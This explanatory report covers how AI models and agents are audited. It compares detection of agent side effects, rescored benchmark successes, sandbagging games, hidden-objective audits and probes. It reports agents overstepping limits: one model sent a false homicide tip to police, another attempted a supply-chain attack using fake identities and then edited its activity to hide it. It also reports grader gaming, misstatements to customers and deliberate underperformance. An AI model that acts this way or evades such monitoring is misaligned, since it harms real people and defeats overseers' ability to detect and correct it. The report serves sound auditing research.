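| What B did | Tests | Before-and-after comparison | Log of actions |
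|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the program's log | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Made the settings file readable by everyone | Missed | Caught, if it covers permissions | Caught |
| Sent the settings to an outside site | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Switched off the login check, then restored it | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A before-and-after comparison can find only the kinds of change it covers. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, records whether a file is executable but not who may read it, and most projects configure it to ignore logs. If the company looked only at Git's list of changes, it would see one corrected line from each agent. A comparison of the whole disk would show the missing log and the new permission, but not whether B or someone else made those changes.

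The upload does not show up in such a comparison, because copying a file does not change the original. The login check is also the same at the end as at the start, although anyone could have got in during those two minutes.

A log of actions has gaps too, because it may list the commands B gave without listing everything they did. If B runs an installation script that alters 200 files, the log might contain one line, while the comparison would show all 200. B might also be able to edit the log. An auditor therefore needs both the log and the comparison, and should keep the log where the agent can't change it.

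### Rescoring successful runs

Cao and colleagues measured how much a check of results can miss. They used τ-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, following written company rules. Its scoring already goes beyond the agent's last message, since it can check whether the database ends in the right state. Cao and colleagues took the runs that counted as successes and asked six more questions about each:

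- Did the agent's actions follow the company's rules?
- Did it describe those rules correctly?
- Did it do what it told the customer it had done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A single "no" turned a success into a failure.

| Model and setting | Original success rate | Rate after the six checks | Share of successes that failed a check |
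|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral beat Kimi in the shop on the original score but lost to it on the new one. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks, but it both succeeded and passed every check in all four attempts at only 24% of them.

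The last column includes successes in which the agent only misquoted a rule or a price, as well as those in which it took a forbidden action. The scoring gives a misquoted baggage rule the same weight as an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that had failed a check. Forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. False statements about rules or data made up 65% of Kimi's violations and 55% of Mistral's.

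GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. The manual review confirmed about 94% to 95% of the failures it reported in the airline runs, so false alarms were rare. But the review did not cover runs that GPT-5 had passed, so it could not show whether GPT-5 was lenient towards itself. The benchmark also has faults, such as the simulated customer sometimes ending the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so that the agent never carried it out and succeeded by accident.

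An agent can also get a good score by cheating. The score alone doesn't show whether it cheated, so CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its own agent evaluations. It found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that gives away the solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

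### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described Claude models acting on real websites in unintended ways. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

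In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page that described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

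The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The change was on a server Anthropic did not control, so comparing Anthropic's machines before and after the run would not have revealed it. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

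### An attack on a real software project

A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions directed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

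In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It researched the maintainers of a public software project, submitted a malicious change to the code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who saw only the edited version would have missed the original, as with B's login check.

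Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. One agent's side effects became part of another's starting conditions, so the runs were not independent tests.

AISI discovered this through its general security monitoring, not from the agents' results. On 28 July the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and reviewed the records of all 122. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

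The setup contributed to the behaviour, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But agents also went beyond it in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### What the replays showed

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, the model relies on a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied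 the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An auditor who relied on the models' answers would have predicted their actions wrongly.

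Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
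| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The two models with a rate of zero had different reasons for not attacking, according to their reasoning traces. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If the traces are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack where there are fewer obstacles.

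The lower rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models may have improved or may have recognised the test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

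### Records that nobody reads

A complete log is useful only if someone searches it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

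The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives more reason for optimism about monitoring. None of the agents it lists effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in a catalogue of known incidents.

### Changed compared with what?

Everything an agent does changes something. Even opening a file can update the record of when it was last used. To decide which changes count as side effects, an auditor needs a baseline state of the environment to compare with the state the agent left.

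One option is for the auditor to compare the environment at the end of the run, s_T, with the starting state, s₀, and list every difference. This is easy to record, but it attributes other people's changes to the agent. If 30 customers each make a booking while B is fixing the date bug, the list will include those 30 bookings.

The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing s_T with the state the environment would have reached by the same time if the agent had done nothing. The 30 bookings would have happened anyway, so they don't count as differences. But the auditor has to estimate that alternative state, perhaps by running a copy of the system without the agent, and an environment that includes the whole internet can't be copied. This baseline also counts the task's benefits as differences. For example, fixing the bug lets customers book for 29 February, and those bookings wouldn't exist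 if the agent had done nothing.

The choice of baseline matters even more when developers train an agent with a penalty for side effects. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a failure of each baseline in 2018. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, a problem known as interference. In the booking example, it could reduce its penalty by blocking customers' orders.

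With the inaction baseline, an agent may do its task and then undo the benefit, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a website will go offline at midnight unless an agent renews its security certificate. Once the agent has renewed the certificate and received its reward, it could reduce its penalty by taking the site down after midnight, because the site would have been offline then if the agent had done nothing.

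Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes the incentive to offset, but some offsetting is desirable. If B has switched off the login check, doing nothing from then on leaves it off, so the penalty gives B no reason to switch it back on.

None of these baselines accounts for whether a change was permitted. The false tip added a single entry to a database, while an ordinary software update may alter thousands of files. In both incidents, investigators mainly considered whether the agents had gone beyond what they were supposed to do. That standard works best when someone has written down the limits in advance, but Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. For a small task, an auditor can instead list the changes the task requires, such as the one line of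 code for the date bug, and investigate any others.

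## Do auditors who look inside find more?

Auditors with access to a model's internals sometimes find problems that other auditors miss, but not reliably. In the largest comparison of auditing agents in this report, well-designed prompts gave the best results, and some tools for reading or altering activations made the agent do worse. Internal tools helped more when the model did not describe itself honestly. Some of the clearest gains came from training the model further or searching its training text.

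### What deeper access makes possible

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They review other people's research and do not compare auditors who had different access to the same model. Some of their points rest on experiments and others on argument.

| What the auditor can do | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail | Experiments, most clearly on image models |
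| Fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities | Experiments in which a few harmful examples undid most of a model's safeguards |
| Search the training data for harmful content | Audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets |
| Study the internals to show that a failure won't occur | Mostly argument, with thorough studies only of simple tasks |
| Use documents and internal test results to choose better tests and hold developers to account | Mostly argument |

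A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input or weight changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to try. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models. But they accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including prompts that people write by hand.

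The argument about internals uses a hypothetical example in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. A black-box auditor can test many conversations and find no pandering, but it might still occur in others. An auditor with access to the model's activations can test whether a classifier can use them to identify the user as conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably has no such information to act on. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, since a better one might succeed.

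An auditor with the weights can still do everything a black-box auditor can, so extra access can't hurt an ideal auditor. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, also prove a limit on how much it can help. Suppose the auditor has to predict a model's answer to a new question from a record of earlier answers and any explanation the model gives. Let I be the average information that an internal tool adds about the new answer, beyond what the auditor already has. For the best possible auditor,

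0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

If I is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), the gain is at most 5 percentage points. If good prompting already reveals everything the tool would reveal, both I and the gain are zero. The lower limit holds because an ideal auditor can ignore useless output, but real auditors have limited time, and a misleading tool can waste it.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

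In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this goal. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, learned from documents about an invented research paper on reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The invented paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

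*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and used prompting, data searches and tools for reading activations. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data.

Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If access made no difference, the one team that failed would still be the black-box team one time in four. The teams may also have differed in skill. Even if access did explain the result, the black-box team lacked both the internals and the data, so the exercise doesn't show which kind of access it needed.

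Later audits of the same model suggest that the training data mattered a lot. One common internal tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into many features that an analyst can label. In an earlier study that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, automated auditors succeeded when the autoencoder's developers had trained it on the documents about the invented paper, and failed when they hadn't. The tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

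Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and several combinations of tools. One tool was a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool Anthropic used to turn Mythos Preview's activations into short descriptions. One copy of the audited model describes the model's activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

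Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The tool raised the success rate at least fourfold, but agents using it still failed in at least 85% of runs. The tool's developers also ran the test, and they revised the automatic grader to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought it had undervalued. They checked the revised grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

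Agents that could search only the early training text, which included the documents about the invented paper, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The latter mostly searched data from the later stages of training, apparently because they expected to find the cause there.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most configurations had one additional tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. A run succeeded if any of the auditor's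 ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor began, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of these techniques without the helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
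| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best techniques don't need the weights, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives. They worked well because the helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper, the agent often neglected the technique it was given. It never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that was available.

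The five internal tools helped with some models and hurt with others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder of two kinds of training against admitting it. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. On the hardest group of models, no internal or black-box tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so the success of the black-box techniques also came mainly from easier models.

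Internal tools helped the agent with some models but not others. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. Two of the black-box techniques each revealed it in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but having the model write the user's next message revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

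A tool can do harm by supplying false leads. When the agent steered a model towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real one. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may depend less on how a tool presents its results, so the low scores may partly reflect the agent they used.

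### When a model won't explain itself

The *Pando* experiments tested whether tools that inspect a model's internals become more useful when the model's explanations are missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to explain it falsely, and a third to give no explanation. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

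| What the agent had | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also the best gradient tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or absent, the best gradient tool added about four or five points. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way.

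The gradient tools helped because they measured how much each fact affected the decision. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the rule used them. The best gradient tool was much better at identifying the right facts than its accuracy suggests, because accuracy also depended on the agent working out the rule's exact thresholds. When the agent had only three decisions to learn from, the tool's advantage over seeing the decisions alone grew to about ten points.

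A simple black-box program almost matched it, scoring 78.5% on the models with false explanations. The program used only the ten decisions and assumed the rule was a decision tree, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know the form of the rule in advance.

How researchers build such test models also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a method that did less damage to their general abilities. They then tested the logit lens, one of the previously unhelpful tools, which converts activations from the middle of a network into token predictions. It tended to become more useful as a model's general abilities recovered. Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore come from damaged test models.

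### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that hides its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, could seem safer than it is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperformers without knowing the password.

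In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly labeling all three normal models as underperformers. In the second phase, they could also train the models and had up to 80 more person-hours, but they still judged only two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model normal.

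The auditors' mistakes in the first phase came largely from relying on transcripts and prompts. The probes correctly flagged one underperformer across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the conflicting evidence hard to interpret. In an earlier trial with five simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked, though they missed one underperformer.

Training was the most effective method. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question, both underperformers showed their full ability, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But normal models' scores sometimes rose too, so the method was better at removing underperformance than at proving it.

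The exercise involved only one team of auditors and ten models across both games, too few to estimate a general detection rate. In the main game, the same people worked on the same five models in both phases, so extra time may have helped them as well as extra access. Taylor and colleagues later found other promising internal methods, but by then they knew which models were underperforming.

### Probes on activations

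A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at some point in a reply, a typical probe calculates

score = w·h + b

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies. Running a probe costs very little, so it suits constant monitoring.

The examples determine what the probe detects. If the deceptive examples also share an unusual style, the probe may respond to the style. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives caused false alarms. A threshold that suits one kind of text may also be wrong for another.

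Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The probe will raise about 110 alarms, and about 100 of them will be false. An auditor then needs another way to check each alarm, such as reading the reply or altering the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

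### Fine-tuning to draw out an ability

Fine-tuning works as a test because a handful of examples can't teach a difficult skill from scratch. If a model's score on hard chemistry questions jumps from 30% to 70% after one correct example, the model could probably already answer them. Similarly, the student's speed in picking up Korean showed that it had learned the language before.

A jump in the score is ambiguous, because the example may have taught an honest model the expected format or encouraged it to take more care. The lack of a jump is also ambiguous, because in Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training on tasks where the underperformers were already doing their best did not draw out the abilities they were hiding elsewhere. An auditor therefore needs at least one correct answer to a question on which the model is underperforming, and this may be hard to get for an ability that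 no human expert has. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to draw out of models with a password than out of models that underperform for reasons of their own.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has versions of a model from before and after a round of training can look for what changed. Wang and colleagues run both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and average the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. They then translate this average into words. If training planted a behaviour related to baking, the words may be about baking even though the passages aren't.

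Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations identified the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts.

The main weakness is that Minder and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually clear traces. A new commercial model normally differs from the previous one because of much broader training, so any average difference would mix many changes together. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and an outside auditor may not have the earlier version. For some restricted models, a saboteur can also plant alterations that nobody can feasibly detect from the weights.

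### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Nearly all of these tests use planted behaviours, because researchers need to know the right answer to score an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to find than behaviours that emerge gradually during ordinary training, since narrow fine-tuning alters a small and readable part of a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether the measured benefits of internal tools carry over to natural behaviours.

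These tests could also understate how well audits work. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberately training a model to fool auditors may produce a harder target than accidental training would. A naturally underperforming model might have to reason about its strategy in its trace, where a monitor could read it. Damage from fine-tuning can also make some internal tools look worse than they are, as may have happened in *Pando*. The success rates in these tests are therefore poor estimates of how often an audit of a real model would succeed, and nobody knows whether they are too high or too low.

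Developers already use some of these tools despite their limits. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Because the descriptions can be wrong, its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. The tool is also too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

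Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy tools that monitor activations, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

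## When is testing outputs enough?

Internal tools have a mixed record, so an auditor might reasonably prefer to test only outputs. This works well for claims about outputs, such as a model's average accuracy or how often it approves loans for different groups. It works less well for claims about untested inputs, what a model could do after someone modifies it, or how it reached a decision.

### The case for outputs

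A model harms people only through its effects, which include its answers, the changes its tools make, its costs and the information it reveals. If two models had the same effects in every situation, they would do the same harm, and a regulator would have no good reason to approve one and ban the other.

Output tests also work on any design. An auditor can give the same 1,000 loan applications to a neural network, a hand-written formula and a human clerk, then compare the decisions. A tool for reading activations must suit the particular network and can't be used on the formula or the clerk. Outsiders can run output tests too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that companies are sharing less about their data and designs as competition grows, which makes black-box methods more attractive. It adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear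 in controlled tests.

Looking inside a model can also mislead an auditor. One small network can have several incompatible explanations, and an auditing agent can do worse with an internal tool than without it. Deeper access also costs money and may expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people can extract training data and copy a model's abilities just by sending it queries, so companies have some reason to be wary of granting more access.

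Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. They argue that this access protects company secrets and private data while keeping audits efficient and easy to standardise. They do not claim that it is always enough, and they acknowledge that it can miss things such as a developer's intentions and manipulation of the audit.

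### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. They compare this to a court, which starts from a legal presumption and requires one side to meet a burden of proof.

Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to give harmful replies to at most 1% of requests, and an auditor sends 1,000 requests drawn at random from real use. A chatbot exactly at the limit would give ten harmful replies on average. It would give 16 or more in just under 5% of such audits, and four or fewer in about 3%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore treat 16 or more harmful replies as evidence of a violation, and four or fewer as evidence of compliance. Any number from 5 to 15 shows neither, so the chatbot passes if the rule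 requires proof of a violation and fails if it requires proof of compliance.

When auditors presume that a system complies, a pass is therefore weak evidence that it does. A chatbot that gave harmful replies to 1.2% of requests would break the rule, but it would still pass about 85% of the time. If the rate were 2%, it would fail about 85% of the time.

Testing outputs suits laws that set standards for outcomes. One example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare results for different groups of applicants and do not examine how the tool reaches those results.

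### How much more access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from seeing more of the audited model, making more queries and using more computation. Their auditor was a small neural network, and they varied its computation by changing its number of parameters.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Queries and computation mattered more than access, as one might expect, because the gap is a property of the outputs. With enough outputs, reading activations would not improve the estimate. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the auditor samples 100 people from each group, chance will typically shift the measured gap by about 7 points. With 10,000 from each group, the typical error is about 0.7 points.

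Access was also decisive in a task that involved telling whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. A plausible response to the wrong input can look just like the real one. Black-box auditors have to trust that the responses come from the system customers will use, and this experiment shows that outputs alone may not reveal when that trust is misplaced.

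The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one hidden layer helped the auditor greatly, but seeing more layers was not crucial. On kinds of lies missing from the auditor's training, more access did not always help, but more computation did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that these resources are partly interchangeable, so an auditor who can't get the weights might negotiate for more queries. How much of one resource it takes to replace another may differ in other audits, because the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources.

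### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem when they began to model human thinking on computers. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Zenon Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's inputs and outputs. A strongly equivalent theory also gives the procedure the person uses.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a more exact definition for procedures. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the corresponding states follow in the same order. He discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for those same inputs, but returns 126 for 6. One rule that fits is

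(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

Another rule ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. The two rules are weakly but not strongly equivalent, because the second doubles n and then subtracts n. A safety auditor would rarely care about that difference. But an auditor who tested only the first five inputs might conclude that the computer returns every number unchanged, a mistake that knowing either rule would prevent.

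Pylyshyn warns against drawing conclusions from a system's behaviour in its usual setting. He imagines a box that emits single and double electrical pulses. The double pulse normally comes first, except after one particular longer signal. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", though an observer might look for the cause in the wiring. If the box sent German or French, the pattern would disappear. Similarly, an auditor who has seen a model do only its usual work may mistake a pattern in that work for a limit on what the model can do.

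Researchers can sometimes learn about a procedure without observing it directly. Pylyshyn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few letters, then timed how long they took to decide whether another letter was among them. Each extra letter on the list added about the same delay whether the answer was yes or no. If people had stopped searching when they found the letter, each extra letter would have added about half as much delay for "yes" as for "no". The equal delays suggest that they always checked the whole list.

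Buller argues that such timings favour one theory over another only if each kind of mental step always corresponds to the same kind of brain process. Otherwise nobody can say how long a step should take. Auditors of AI systems face a more practical version of this problem, because a reply may be slow either because the model took more steps or because the server was busy.

### A machine that looks up its replies

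The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, devised a thought experiment about a machine that converses like a person without thinking. It works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible.
2. A person types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
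3. The person answers. The machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, picks one of them and continues.

Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. That process need not be human, and he accepts that Martians who thought very differently from us could still be intelligent.

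Nobody could build Block's full machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence.

A real system that answers a wide range of new questions can't have stored all the answers, so its outputs reveal something about its process. But a model could memorise the answers to a published test of 12,000 questions, get a perfect score and fail on similar questions it had never seen.

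Block's argument is about intelligence, so it doesn't show that a safety auditor should care about process for its own sake. If the machine gave the same replies as a persuasive person, it would mislead just as many people. The auditor needs to know about the lookup table because it helps predict what the machine will do next. For example, the table has no replies beyond the first hour and contains nothing about events after the programmers finished it. Block accepts both limits, but replies that people can't converse forever either and that an intelligent person may not follow the news. The limits don't weaken his argument, but either could make a successful test misleading.

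Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity is more directly useful for safety. A disposition is what a system does in response to an input, while a capacity is what it could do if its internal state were suitable. His example is an intelligent machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. It has the capacity to give intelligent answers but not the disposition. Similarly, a sandbagging model has the capacity to do what it hides, but not the disposition. Ordinary output tests measure dispositions, but an auditor checking for dangerous abilities needs to know about capacities.

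### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears if "output" includes costs, actions and stored data as well as answers. A full record of these would have shown *Logger*'s file, the $50,000 bill that an agent ran up, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But an auditor needs more than black-box access to get such a record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies server logs, prompts and records of tool calls as grey-box access. A business that uses another company's model may have them, while a regulator who arrives after an incident usually has to ask for them.

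Even a perfect test record covers only the inputs someone tried. Testing random samples of real use can put an upper limit on how often ordinary failures occur, but not on failures whose triggers become common only later. To rule those out, an auditor has to know something about how the model works or who might have tampered with it.

Tests also describe a model as it was when tested. The two student models whose teacher had never learned Korean gave nearly the same outputs until researchers trained them further. That experiment's evidence still came from outputs, so it doesn't refute the output-only view. But the researchers had to be able to train the models, and nobody can try every modification a future user might make.

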